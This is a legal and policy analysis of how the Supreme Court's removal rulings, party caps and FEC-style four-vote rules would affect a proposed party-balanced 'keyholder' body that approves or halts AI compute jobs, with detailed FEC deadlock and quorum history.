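
### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The justices treated the central bank differently. In August 2025 Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), an analysis for US lawmakers by the Congressional Research Service, reports that the Court ruled on her case the same day as Slaughter's and, by five votes to four, let her stay in office while she challenges her dismissal. A president must first tell a governor the charges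 and give her a chance to answer them, and Trump had not done so. The lower courts still have to decide whether he had sufficient cause.

The majority also held that the governors' protection is constitutional, although the government had not disputed it. The Court reasoned that the Federal Reserve is the successor to two national banks that influenced the currency, which early Congresses created and kept outside the president's full control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between this holding and the FTC ruling. The Congressional Research Service concludes that other officials who want protection may need to point to a similar precedent from the founding era.

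The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect judges of specialist courts such as the Tax Court from removal. These judges lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges. The Court also said nothing definite about "inferior officers", the officials who work under an agency's head. Members of a keyholder body would probably not count as inferior officers if nobody in the government supervised their votes.

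### Why a cap cannot keep the minority in place

A party cap limits how many members can come from one party but sets no minimum for the other, so a five-seat body with a cap of three can lawfully split 3–2, 3–0 or 1–0. Dismissing the opposition does not violate the cap because it adds no members from the president's party. The cap only prevents a president from adding a fourth member of his own party. Minority members stayed in office because they had for-cause protection and because presidents usually filled the opposing seats, but by 2026 commissions could no longer rely on either.

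Piper's *Dismantling Independence*, written for the Partnership for Public Service, counts the effects a little over a year into Trump's second term. Of 33 full-time boards and commissions, 23 had some rule on party balance, and nine of those 23 (39 percent) had no Democratic member left. Trump had fired or tried to fire 16 Democrats from 11 party-balanced bodies, and over the same period the Senate had confirmed 12 new Republicans and no Democrats. Piper also found that Trump had fired or tried to fire members with for-cause protection in 20 cases. These 20 cases appear to overlap with the 16 above, so adding them would exaggerate the total. All these figures predate the Court's ruling, and appointments or resignations may have changed them since.

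The firings had opposite effects on different bodies. At the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which orders recalls of dangerous goods, Trump removed three Democrats in May 2025. One of the two remaining Republicans then resigned, leaving the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, as the only member of the five-seat commission. The commission has delegated its full authority to him. According to Piper, the agency under Feldman has kept issuing safety standards and settling with companies, and has changed how it weighs costs and benefits in a way that puts a lower value on children's lives.

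Two other agencies, the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board (which hears appeals from federal employees), lost their quorums and could not decide cases for several months. The administration was dismissing federal staff in large numbers during those months, and they had no board to hear their appeals.

Reiter's *The Likely Weakened Role of “Independent Agencies” in a Post-Humphrey’s Executor World* adds the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to the list of bodies that lost a quorum. He points out that a president who dislikes an agency's mission can now fire enough members to stop its work and then leave the seats empty, since nothing obliges him to nominate replacements. A president can therefore use dismissals to run an agency with a low quorum through his own party, or to halt one with a high quorum without asking Congress.

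These dismissals also undercut an argument for party caps. Feinstein and Hemel defended the caps partly because they help a new president win a majority sooner, through the first vacancy among the other party's seats. A president who can remove the other party's commissioners on his first day no longer needs that help.

Only custom had protected some commissioners. Reiter notes that the FCC's statute has never restricted the president's power to fire commissioners, yet minority-party members served for decades under presidents of the other party. Reiter lists the SEC among the agencies with protection written into law, but Gorsuch says that its statute contains none and that people behaved as if it did. That custom has weakened too. At a Senate hearing in December 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the agency was not independent, and within hours the FCC removed the word "independent" from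 its description of itself on its website.

Of the federal commissions that the ruling threatens, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is probably the closest in function to a keyholder body for AI compute, because it regulates a technology that could do great harm if operated carelessly. Sotomayor's dissent gives nuclear energy as its first example of work that Congress and presidents have chosen to keep at a distance from party politics. She expects the ruling to turn this commission and dozens of others into ordinary parts of the executive branch. The majority did not rule on the commission's members, but nothing in the opinion suggests that an agency would be exempt because the technology it regulates is dangerous or requires expertise to regulate.

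### Are party caps themselves constitutional?

So far presidents have emptied the opposition's seats without openly breaking a cap. Sharfman and Morgan, in *The President Is Not Required to Appoint Officers of the Opposing Party*, argue that Trump could go further and give those seats to Republicans. They wrote before the ruling, when Caroline Crenshaw's resignation had left two vacancies on the SEC. They reason that if Congress may not limit whom the president dismisses, it may not limit whom he can appoint, because either limit would take away part of a power that belongs to him alone. Reiter dislikes the result but reasons similarly that a president who can fire every Democrat should not have to nominate any.

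Spitalnick replies in *Constitutional Institutional Equilibrium* that the analogy is mistaken because removal and appointment are different powers. The Constitution does not mention removal in general, so a court can infer that this power belongs to the president. It does mention appointment, and it divides that power between the president and the Senate. Congress has also set qualifications for offices from the beginning. The first attorney general had to be "learned in the law", and later statutes required the head of the federal emergency agency to have relevant expertise. Spitalnick regards a party cap as another such qualification.

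The comparison with legal training is not very close. A lawyer stays qualified no matter who else holds office, but under a party cap, a Republican can become ineligible when another Republican joins the commission. Expertise also helps an official carry out the president's program, while a cap is meant to bring in people who may resist it. Roberts ends his opinion by saying that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" a president with people he cannot work with, and opponents of caps will surely quote that line.

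The ruling also gives defenders of caps a new argument. Because a president can dismiss a cross-party appointee immediately or leave the seat empty, the cap now restricts him so little that a court might see no serious intrusion on his power, though this also makes the cap less worth defending.

A president and a friendly Senate could ignore a party cap without a court ever ruling on whether it is valid. Sharfman and Morgan observe that the Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee who would break the cap, but that if it consents, hardly anyone could sue. A disappointed Democrat has no right to a nomination. A company under investigation would have to prove that a commission of five Republicans had treated it worse than one with three Republicans and two Democrats would have.

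Doubts about an agency's structure can also undermine its decisions. Reiter describes how a federal appeals court blocked labor proceedings against SpaceX and two other companies in August 2025 because the labor board's protections from removal were probably unconstitutional. He expected businesses to challenge other agencies the same way. Now that the Supreme Court has ruled on removal, such challenges may be less effective. But if a keyholder body refused a company, the company could still challenge any unusual rule about who holds the keys, and ask a court to suspend the refusal in the meantime.

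### Quorum and supermajority rules as a substitute

If Congress cannot protect commissioners from removal, it might still control how many of them must agree. Three days after the ruling, the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) listed this among several options. Congress could require a quorum, which many commissions lack, and the Senate could then stop a commission from acting by refusing to confirm nominees. Or Congress could require a supermajority, so that a commission would need at least one minority vote. Either rule might make an agency slow or unable to act, according to the analysis.

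How well these rules still work after a dismissal depends on their exact wording. Suppose a body has five seats, no party may hold more than three, and the president's party holds three. The president fires the other two members and later gives one of the empty seats to a friendly independent, which the cap permits.

| Rule for acting | After the two dismissals | After the independent joins |
|---|---|---|
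| Majority of members in office | President's party acts alone | President's party acts alone |
| Two-thirds of members in office | President's party acts alone | President's party acts alone |
| Three votes | President's party acts alone if all three agree | Any three of the four can act |
| Quorum of four, then a majority of those present | Body cannot act | President's party acts alone if the independent attends |
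| Four votes | Body cannot act | Body acts if all four agree |

A supermajority defined as a share of the members in office gives no protection, because each dismissal lowers the number of votes required. The number has to be fixed and higher than the cap on members from one party. Requiring four votes is a better safeguard against capture by one party than requiring a quorum of four, because the quorum only guarantees that someone from outside the president's party holds a seat, not that this person agrees.

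Even that safeguard depends on who the fourth person is. The president can choose an independent who shares his views and, if the appointee casts an inconvenient vote, dismiss them and try another. Previous presidents rarely gave cross-party seats to independents, and they could not fire the ones who disappointed them. The protection that a cap was supposed to provide would then come from the Senate, which would have to confirm each replacement. Confirmation is a real obstacle if the Senate is hostile to the president, but mostly a delay if it is friendly.

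Dismissals also affect the members who keep their seats. The Court in *Humphrey's Executor* thought it obvious that someone who holds office at another person's pleasure cannot be expected to resist that person's will. If the member with the fourth vote wants to keep the job, that member may not use the formal veto.

Under the four-vote rule, firing the two minority members also leaves the body unable to act. If keyholders must approve a training run before it starts, people who mainly fear misuse can tolerate this, because the president can no longer start a run. If keyholders instead have to order dangerous jobs to stop, the firings let those jobs continue.

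Congress would find it difficult to pass such rules for existing agencies. The rules would reduce the president's new control, so he would have reason to veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch describes the general problem as a ratchet, in which Congress can hand power over by simple majority but needs far more votes to take it back. Passing the voting rule would be easier for a new keyholder body, because Congress could write it into the law that creates the body, and a president who wanted the body for other reasons might sign that law.

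Courts might also object to a four-vote rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to impose general procedures on agencies, such as those for making regulations, but a rule designed to give the opposition a veto is less neutral. Under Roberts's reasoning, officials should not use the president's power against his wishes, and a challenger could argue that a commissioner who withholds the fourth vote does this. Defenders would likely reply that the president keeps his power of supervision because he may dismiss that commissioner at any time. That defense is reasonable, but it relies on the same power that makes the minority's veto fragile.

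### Would keyholders exercise executive power?

All of this applies to a US keyholder body only if its members would exercise executive power. The Supreme Court declined to define the term fully, but it said that an agency uses executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. A federal body that decided, under a statute, whether a company could start a training run would almost certainly be doing this. Its refusals would bind the company much as the FTC's orders do, and any general standards it set for approving jobs would resemble the FTC's rules. It seems unlikely to matter that chips would enforce the refusals without an agency lawyer having to go to court.

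Congress can still create independent bodies to help it with its own work, for instance by investigating and reporting. A panel that examined large computing jobs and published its findings might qualify, and its members might keep their protection from removal. But a keyholder has the power to stop a job, which goes well beyond informing Congress. *Buckley v. Valeo* also bars congressional leaders from appointing the members of a body with that power.

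The case for exemption is weakest where party balance would be most useful. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about leaders who use AI to seize power, and the computing jobs involved might belong to the military or the intelligence agencies. Keyholders who could block those jobs would restrain the president where his constitutional authority is strongest. Even Sotomayor, who would let Congress protect FTC commissioners from removal, says in a footnote that the Court could step in if a law kept the president from carrying out his own functions in war or foreign affairs.

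The known exceptions offer keyholders little help. AI compute has no counterpart among the institutions of the founding era, so the argument for exempting the Federal Reserve would not cover them. Congress could try giving a key to the Federal Reserve's governors, who now have the most secure tenure of any US regulators, but Sotomayor asks what happens to their exemption if Congress adds functions that the early national banks never had. Keyholders who heard each application as a judge hears a case might argue that they resemble the Tax Court, but the majority classed the FTC's judicial proceedings as executive and did not explain why specialist courts might be different.

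Members of a private body would be better protected from removal by the president. The Court remarks that Congress has chartered organizations, including the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, without giving them any executive power. AI developers and data-centre owners could set up a party-balanced keyholder body by contract, and the president would have no authority to dismiss its members, but it would bind only the companies that signed. If Congress then required everyone else to get the body's approval, the members would be carrying out a federal mandate against private parties, and a court could well conclude that the president must be able to remove them.

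## The Federal Election Commission: how a three-three split deadlocks

Congress could protect an opposition party's veto by requiring more votes than any one party may hold. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, has had such a rule since the 1970s. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and most decisions need four votes. Democrats and Republicans have usually held three seats each, so the FEC's voting record is a good guide to how an evenly split keyholder body might act.

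### Why Congress chose six seats and four votes

Congress created the FEC in 1974, after controversial fundraising in the presidential campaigns of the 1960s and the Watergate scandal. A regulator of campaign money can investigate a candidate's donors in the middle of an election, so a party that controlled it could use it against the other. Senator Alan Cranston, a Democrat, warned that the FEC might become "a tool for harassment by future imperial presidents". *Oversight of the Federal Election Commission* (Smith, 2019) attributes the agency's unusual structure to this fear. Bradley Smith is a Republican who chaired the FEC in 2005 and founded a group that defends political speech against regulation.

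Other senators worried that the FEC would do too little. CREW's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington* (2026) quotes Walter Mondale on the "history of weak enforcement of campaign finance laws" and a colleague who feared the agency would be a "toothless lapdog". CREW is a watchdog group that often files complaints with the FEC.

Since 1976, when Congress rewrote the law after *Buckley v. Valeo*, the president has nominated all six commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation. By custom, presidents filled the other party's seats with people recommended by that party's leaders in Congress. The FEC needs four votes to investigate, sue, settle, make new rules or issue advisory opinions, which tell someone whether a planned activity is legal (Garrett, *Federal Election Commission*, 2023).

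The statute bars any party from holding more than three seats, but the even split between the parties is a custom. Steven Walther, who served until 2022, called himself an independent, but he had represented the Democratic senator Harry Reid in an election recount, got his seat on Reid's recommendation and often voted with the Democrats.

Neither party would have accepted a regulator that the other could direct, according to Executive Functions' *The Federal Election Commission After Slaughter*. The four-vote rule reassured both, but it did not address Mondale's concern, so Congress added an anti-deadlock mechanism, a rule that moves a blocked decision elsewhere. A person whose complaint the FEC dismisses, or fails to act on within 120 days, can sue the FEC. If the court finds that the FEC acted unlawfully and the agency does not correct this, the person can sue the alleged offender directly.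 End Citizens United PAC (2024), a Democratic-leaning group that has used this right, quotes a judge who called it "the countermeasure to otherwise predictable deadlock".

### One complaint from start to finish

The Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity (CHGO) was a nonprofit group that ran political advertisements in 2010. The complaint against it got further than many contested cases but still ended without a penalty. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner who had been on the losing side of many such disputes, describes the case in *Dysfunction and Deadlock* (2017), which she published as she resigned.

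A complaint must be sworn and notarized. The FEC's lawyers send a copy to the accused, who may reply. The lawyers then recommend what the commissioners should do. If all the commissioners accept the recommendation in writing, they don't need to meet. Otherwise they discuss the case in a closed session.

The complaint alleged that CHGO had not reported more than $2 million of advertisements and had left out the required disclaimers. The lawyers recommended that the commissioners find "reason to believe" that CHGO had broken the law. They also thought CHGO should have registered as a political committee, which would have forced it to disclose how it raised and spent money. A finding of reason to believe takes four votes, although it means only that a violation may have occurred and should be investigated. The commissioners deadlocked on some of the recommendations and approved a limited investigation.

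The investigators found that CHGO had spent $4.77 million on political advertisements in 2010, 85 percent of its spending that year. To go further, four commissioners had to vote to find probable cause that it had broken the law and to open settlement talks, which the statute calls conciliation. Three commissioners refused, so the FEC closed the file. Had they agreed, the FEC would have needed four votes again to approve a settlement or, if the talks failed, to sue.

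A case must pass several votes, and three commissioners can block it at any of them. Delay also helps the accused, because the FEC generally has only five years from the violation to bring a case.

By default, a tied vote changes nothing. After a tied enforcement vote, the accused faces no finding and no penalty. If the commissioners tie on a proposed rule, the old one stays in force. A tie on an advisory opinion is more awkward because the requester gets no answer and may still be prosecuted for going ahead. Garrett notes that campaign lawyers disagree about how to interpret a tie, with some treating it as an opportunity to test the limits of the law and others as leaving the question open.

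A tied vote at the FEC therefore blocks enforcement, just as a tie would let a computing job continue if a keyholder body had to vote to halt it. If the body instead had to approve the job in advance, a tie would prevent it from starting.

### How often the commissioners deadlock

For about thirty years the commission seldom deadlocked. Smith cites the political scientist Michael Franz, who found that only 2.8 percent of votes on enforcement matters between 1996 and 2006 ended in deadlock. Ravel's office counted the votes in every case closed between 2006 and 2016, except votes to close files. She also cites counts by the advocacy group Public Citizen and in the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Election Commission*.

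Franz also studied advisory opinions. *Fixing the FEC*, from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favors stronger enforcement, covers them too. The three Republican commissioners published their own figure in September 2016. The table shows how much the results depend on what each count included.

| Source | What the percentage measures | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
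| Franz | Enforcement votes | 2.8% (1996–2006) | |
| Public Citizen | Enforcement votes | 0.9% (2003) | 22.5% (2013) |
| Ravel | Substantive votes in closed cases | 2.9% (2006) | 30% (2016) |
| Ravel | Closed cases with at least one deadlocked vote | 4.2% (2006) | 37.5% (2016) |
| Ravel | Cases that closed because of a deadlock | 0% (2006) | 12.5% (2016) |
| Congressional Research Service | Closed enforcement matters | 13% (2008–09) | 24.4% (2014) |
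| Republican commissioners | All recorded votes | | 14% (January–September 2016) |
| Franz | Requests for advisory opinions | 3.7% (1977–2012, whole period) | 20% (2012) |
| Brennan Center | Requests for advisory opinions, yearly average | 4.9% (1975–2007) | 24.1% (2008–18) |

Deadlocks rose steeply in every count that covers both periods. But nine Republican former commissioners denied in a letter to Congress that deadlocks had become more common, according to the Investigative Reporting Workshop.

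The Republican commissioners' 14 percent is lower than Ravel's figure for the same year because they counted all 394 recorded votes. Of these, 20 approved the minutes of earlier meetings, dozens concerned staff salaries and promotions, and more than 50 dealt with routine fines. The commissioners agreed on those matters, as expected.

The FEC's own data for 2018, which a House committee requested, show even more clearly how the share of split cases depends on which cases are counted. Of the cases that the commissioners discussed in closed session, 59 percent had at least one vote that fell short of four. Including cases that they decided in writing, without a meeting, lowers the share to 26 percent. Adding two programs for simpler matters, one of which imposes preset fines for late or missing reports, lowers it to 15 percent. The number of split cases is the same throughout. For every 100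 cases discussed in closed session, these percentages imply about 127 decided in writing and 166 in the two programs.

Smith thinks that 15 percent is acceptable. That figure fairly describes the FEC's whole caseload, but a unanimous fine for a late report does not show that commissioners can agree on a hard case. The 59 percent figure overstates deadlock because it includes cases in which the commissioners split over a preliminary question or the size of a fine but later found four votes for a result.

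Public Citizen's deadlock percentage rose partly because the commissioners voted less often. The group counted 1,036 votes in 2003 and only 204 in 2013, so its percentages correspond to about 9 deadlocks in the first year and 46 in the second. If the commissioners had voted as often in 2013 as in 2003, the same 46 deadlocks would have been 4.4 percent of votes.

The share of cases that closed because of deadlock rose from zero in 2006 to 12.5 percent in 2016, according to Ravel's count, which is the best measure of how often deadlock ends a case. This probably understates the effect of the veto. Commissioners who want a full investigation may accept a narrow one because four of them will support nothing broader, and the case is then recorded as an agreement. Deadlocked cases also tend to be the more contentious ones. Truthout's *Why the Government's Top Campaign Finance Watchdogs Have No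 Teeth* reported that of 20 cases that ended in fines in 2016, 14 came from within the FEC and involved plain violations such as an unfiled annual report.

The cause of the rise is less clear. The four-vote rule was the same in 1996 as in 2016, so it can't be the whole explanation, and Smith concludes that critics are wrong to blame the structure. The deadlock rate jumped, so gradual partisan sorting doesn't fully explain it either, although a veto does block more when the two sides agree on less. The Brennan Center's figures change in 2008, when several new commissioners took office at once. One of them, the Republican Don McGahn, later said that he was "not enforcing the law as Congress passed it", although he added that he meant to enforce it as the courts had upheld it. Ravel's figures jump in 2013, after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Citizens United* (2010) had freed corporations to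 spend on campaigns and raised new questions about disclosure. A few determined commissioners probably began to use a veto that had been available all along.

### What courts do with a tied vote

A judge who reviews an FEC dismissal needs to know the FEC's reason for it, but after a 3–3 vote no reason has the support of four commissioners. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears these cases, sent a case back for an explanation from the commissioners who had voted no. In 1992 it called such commissioners the "controlling group" and treated their statement of reasons as the FEC's own, even though three commissioners are too few to open an investigation. Judges then gave the statement the deference they would give to an agency's decision, a practice that critics call "deadlock deference".

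The court went further in 2018, after CREW challenged the dismissal of the CHGO complaint. A panel ruled that it could not review the dismissal at all because the controlling commissioners had relied on prosecutorial discretion, an agency's freedom to decide which cases are worth pursuing. In a separate opinion in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. FEC*, a judge wrote that letting three commissioners block both enforcement and review "certainly seems contrary to Congress's intent" and suggested that perhaps only four or more commissioners should be able to invoke discretion.

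The 2018 ruling still allowed courts to review some dismissals that rested on a reading of the law. The court ruled out much of that review in 2021, in a case about New Models, a nonprofit that had given money to independent political groups. *FEC's Prosecutorial Discretion Deemed Unreviewable by DC Circuit Again* (2021) explains that the commissioners had dismissed the complaint for legal reasons "and in exercise of our prosecutorial discretion". The panel held that those added words were enough to prevent review.

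In December 2022 the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case. Judge Neomi Rao, joined by three colleagues, wrote that courts cannot review an executive agency's enforcement discretion. In a dissent reproduced by Election Law Blog, Judge Patricia Millett objected that the ruling let a minority within an agency make extensive legal determinations and then escape review with "a fleeting reference to prosecutorial discretion".

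A later pair of complaints shows that the reasons commissioners give for a dismissal can determine whether a court will review it. In 2018 End Citizens United complained to the FEC about Senator Rick Scott's campaign and New Republican PAC, a political group that supported him. According to the FEC's summary, the commissioners split 3–3 in May 2021 on whether there was reason to believe that anyone had broken the law, and then closed the file. The three who voted no justified one dismissal by citing the cost of an investigation and the FEC's backlog, and the other by arguing that the evidence did not show a violation. The appeals court held that the first dismissal was unreviewable, but it reviewed the second and upheld it (Rao 2024).

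In another case, a panel of the court reached the same conclusion about discretion. JD Supra's *FEC Update with Matt Petersen* reports that the panel was unanimous and treated limited resources and the risk of losing in court as separate from the legal merits.

In October 2024 the full court withdrew the panel's judgment in the End Citizens United case and agreed to rehear it. The judges heard nearly three hours of argument in February 2025, and several sounded skeptical of the court's earlier rulings, according to a news report republished by End Citizens United. They had still not ruled by July 10, 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Happened to End Citizens United PAC v. FEC?* (2026). Until they do, the decisions of 2018 and 2021 remain binding. Under those decisions, a court can review a complainant's deadlocked case only if the commissioners who blocked it relied solely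 on their reading of the law, and those same commissioners write the statement of reasons. CREW's *FEC's failure to enforce the law must be able to be challenged* calls this a "superpower" for a minority of the FEC.

### Refusing to close the file

The Democrats on the FEC found another way to get deadlocked cases into court. The law keeps a complaint confidential while it is pending, so the FEC takes a final vote to close the file and publish it. That vote also needs four commissioners. For decades it was a formality, and commissioners who had just lost on the merits joined in closing the case. From about 2018 some of them stopped doing so. Moore (2025), in *The Positive Power of Three at the FEC*, says that the plan, known informally as Project Ripcord, ran until 2022. It worked like this:

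1. The commissioners split 3–3 on whether to investigate.
2. The three who favor enforcement vote against closing the file, so it stays open and secret.
3. After 120 days, the complainant sues the FEC for failing to act.
4. The FEC needs four votes to defend itself in court. The same three refuse, and no one appears on its behalf.
5. The court finds that the FEC has unlawfully failed to act and orders it to do so.
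6. If the FEC still does nothing, the complainant may sue the alleged offender directly.

In a statement defending her votes, Democratic commissioner Ellen Weintraub (2022) wrote that she made "zero apologies for using every tool I can find to get the law enforced", including the private suits that Congress had written into the law.

The Institute for Free Speech (2026), the group that Smith founded, argues that the tactic deceives judges. In the Institute's view, the case is over once the commissioners have considered the complaint and failed to reach four votes. But the judge sees an open file and no defense, and may conclude that the FEC has done nothing. Republican commissioners who tell the court about the vote risk a fine for breaking confidentiality. The Institute compares the Democrats to an appeals judge who holds back a decision, hoping that a colleague will die or retire.

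CREW replies that the four-vote rule exists to protect complainants as well as the accused, so dropping a case should require agreement across party lines, just as pursuing it does. It adds that the accused can consent to disclosure, which would let the court learn of the tied vote. Both briefs concern a complaint by Giffords, a gun-control group, against the National Rifle Association. CREW says the judge in that case knew about the deadlocked votes and still found that the FEC had failed to act.

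Courts have disagreed about whether a deadlock dismisses a complaint. In 2023 one judge held that it does and that the FEC had broken the law by leaving the file open. Another decided that a deadlock might not be a final dismissal but did count as acting on the complaint. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled that "deadlock dismissal" was only a "convenient shorthand" and that a complaint remained pending until the FEC voted to close the file.

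The Institute has a good point about the text of the law. The statute lists the actions that need four votes, and dismissal is not among them. The FEC itself added the vote to close the file, which lets three commissioners keep a case open, just as three can prevent an investigation. The same could happen in a keyholder body if its rules did not set when missing signatures count as a refusal.

### Protection for both parties, or for nobody's enforcement

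Smith thinks the FEC should do nothing when its commissioners split evenly, whether they vote as partisans or as experts. If they vote for their party's interests, an odd-numbered commission would let the majority party punish its opponents. If they are experts who honestly disagree, an even division is a poor reason to punish anyone. He mentions the FCC's party-line votes on major orders and says a comparable share of party-line findings against candidates would be a "crisis of democratic legitimacy".

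He also notes that people who want strict enforcement use the four-vote rule. When Republicans complained that some investigations were partisan, a reform group answered that none could have gone ahead without at least one Republican vote. After *Citizens United*, the FEC took almost five years to repeal the rules it had made obsolete, mainly because commissioners who favored regulation held out for new disclosure requirements. The veto also hurts people who want looser rules. According to the Brennan Center, a proposal to relax the limits on party fundraising made no progress after 2015.

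Ravel argues that, as a result, the law no longer restrains anyone willing to test it. She cites a *New York Times* report that campaigns had learned from the Republican commissioners' votes what they could get away with, which created a body of "unofficial law". Total penalties in enforcement cases fell from more than $5.5 million in 2006 to $595,425 in 2016. Fewer violations or narrower court rulings could explain part of that fall, but the FEC was also turning down cases that its own lawyers wanted to investigate.

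The two sides partly agree on why the commission deadlocks. Ravel and Trevor Potter, another former commissioner, wrote to congressional leaders that Republican commissioners "largely refuse to enforce the law against anybody, Democrat or Republican". Smith says the real dispute is about how far the government may regulate political speech. If they are right, most deadlocks have little to do with Cranston's fear that a president would use the FEC against his opponents. The rule lets a party block cases against its opponents as well as its friends, so commissioners who dislike the law can block both.

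The protection may still have value, because a veto may discourage commissioners from proposing partisan cases in the first place, and those cases would never appear in the count of deadlocks. Commissioners interviewed on a podcast hosted by Jan Baran, including Shana Broussard, a Democrat, said that the structure is difficult to work with but prevents the "weaponization" of enforcement. A breakdown of deadlocks by the party of the accused would help distinguish protection against partisan enforcement from simple opposition to the law, but none of the counts above includes one.

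A more cynical explanation is that both parties like having a weak regulator. Members of Congress write the FEC's rules, set its budget and recommend its commissioners, and the FEC regulates their campaigns. Executive Functions argues that the parties value the FEC most for the power it gives each of them to block important decisions, which reformers see as its main defect. Smith gives some evidence for this explanation, although he draws a different conclusion from it. Congress had left the pay for the FEC's top lawyer and staff director so low that the jobs were almost impossible to fill, and in 2019 the Senate's minority party had not put forward names for vacant seats.

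This evidence is suggestive at best. A party can want a veto over its rival's use of the FEC without wanting the FEC to be ineffective, and Congress neglects the pay scales of many agencies. House Democrats also voted in 2019 to change the FEC's structure, which seems unlikely if both parties were content with it. Smith notes, however, that the change would have taken effect only after the next presidential election, when Democrats might have hoped to control the new commission.

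The danger for a keyholder body would be greatest if both parties depended on the companies whose computing jobs it reviewed, or had their own reasons to want the jobs to go ahead. Party balance would not protect against this, because it only works as a check when one party opposes what the other wants.

### Would an odd number of commissioners help?

Reformers usually propose to prevent ties by changing the number of seats to three, five or seven. The Brennan Center recommends an odd number of members with at least one political independent, along with a chair who has real authority, a new enforcement process and effective term limits. H.R. 1, a reform bill, passed the House in 2019 but never became law.

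If the FEC had an odd number of commissioners and no other safeguard, the larger party could open investigations into its opponents without any of their votes, which the FEC's design was meant to prevent. In 2019, Smith asked House Democrats whether they would be comfortable with a partisan majority appointed by President Trump.

The Brennan Center's proposal to give each party two seats and an independent the fifth would end most deadlocks, but the independent would then decide every case on which the parties disagreed. Walther's career shows how hard it is to find an independent whom both parties trust. He may have been as independent as he said, but few people in Washington doubted that he held a Democratic seat.

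The proposal has also become riskier since it was made. The FEC's statute never protected commissioners from removal, but presidents customarily left the other party's members in place. Trump broke that custom by firing Weintraub, and *Trump v. Slaughter* now makes it very unlikely that Congress could protect commissioners from removal. Under a 2–2–1 split, a president could replace the independent with a friendly one, subject to Senate confirmation, and have the three votes he needed without removing any of the other party's members.

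Capturing the present FEC would take more work, because even after firing all three opposing commissioners, a president would need a fourth vote from a sympathetic independent. But a president who wants to shield his own side doesn't have to capture the FEC, because an inactive commission shields it too. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FEC has lacked the members to act since 2025. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, can still bring criminal cases against his opponents, and Executive Functions expects it to fill the gap. The four-vote rule prevents one party from misusing the FEC, but it doesn't restrain other agencies that can do similar harm.

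Another option is to keep six seats and require only three votes to open an investigation, but still require four for settlements and lawsuits. Either party could then investigate alone but would need another vote to punish anyone. Smith would presumably object that an investigation during a campaign is itself a punishment, since it costs money and might leak. The change would also have done little in the CHGO case, where three commissioners refused to go on after the investigators had already found where the money went.

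## The Federal Election Commission and the Election Assistance Commission without a quorum

A deadlocked commission can still decide everything its members agree on. In 2018 the FEC's commissioners fell short of four votes in only 15 percent of their whole caseload. When the FEC has fewer than four members, it can't decide even the matters its members agree on, because no vote can reach four. It has lost its quorum four times, most recently on May 1, 2025, and it still had only two members at the start of December 2026.

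The table compares a full commission that splits evenly on disputed questions with one that has too few members.

| Work | Six members, split 3–3 on disputed questions | Fewer than four members |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed complaint | No investigation, and four votes can close the file | Stays pending |
| Complaint on which members agree | Members settle or dismiss it | Stays pending |
| Easy request for an advisory opinion | Members answer it | No answer |
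| New lawsuit over the FEC's own delay | FEC defends itself if four members agree | FEC cannot defend itself |
| Contracts and acting appointments | Members approve them | Members approve them only with a vote from each side |
| Campaign finance reports | Staff publish them | Staff publish them |

The commissioners have usually closed a case after deadlocking on it, but nobody can close a case without a quorum. The person accused of breaking the law then waits as long as the person who complained.

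### The gaps of 2008, 2019 and 2020

The FEC first lost its quorum at the start of 2008. Some commissioners held recess appointments, which are temporary appointments a president can make without a vote while the Senate is away. Garrett recounts that these expired while the Senate was still considering nominees, leaving one Republican and one Democrat. The two met in public to discuss requests for advisory opinions but could not vote on them, and some lawyers objected that they had no authority even to discuss them. The Senate confirmed new members that June, and they inherited a backlog.

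The FEC lost its quorum in August 2019, when the Republican Matthew Petersen left and only three members remained. Two other commissioners had resigned in 2017 and 2018 and had not been replaced. President Trump had nominated Trey Trainor for Petersen's seat two years earlier, but the Senate held no hearing on him until March 2020. The Senate confirmed Trainor 976 days after his first nomination, according to *Trump Finally Nominated New FEC Commissioners. But Their Confirmations Could Languish* (2026), from the Washington news outlet NOTUS.

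Trainor took office on June 5, 2020. Four weeks later another Republican, Caroline Hunter, resigned, and the FEC lost its quorum again until December.

### From six members to two

In January 2025 the FEC had three Democrats and three Republicans. Four of them left that year:

- Sean Cooksey, a Republican, resigned on January 20 to become counsel to Vice President JD Vance. Five members remained.
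- Trump dismissed the chair, the Democrat Ellen Weintraub, in a letter dated January 31. Four remained.
- Allen Dickerson, a Republican, resigned on April 30, the day his term ended. Three remained, one too few.
- Trainor, the last Republican, left on October 3 to join a law firm and run for Congress. Two Democrats remained, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum.

Weintraub called her dismissal illegal but did not challenge it in court. It took both her firing and the first two resignations to end the FEC's quorum. If she had stayed, Dickerson's departure would have left four members, enough for a quorum until Trainor left five months later.

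### Seventeen months without a resolved case

Between May 2025 and early October 2026, the FEC resolved no enforcement cases and approved no new penalties. In the 12 months before that, it had closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties, according to agency records cited in CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026). That averages about $5,600 per case, so many probably ended in a small fine or none. A working commission might well have cleared some of the people now waiting for a decision.

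CBS News also reports that the backlog doubled in a year, from 154 cases to 307. During that year, Broussard, who chaired the FEC, put it at 190 in December 2025 and later at 195, according to NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026). If these cases were all counted the same way, most of the increase came as the 2026 elections approached and candidates filed complaints against each other.

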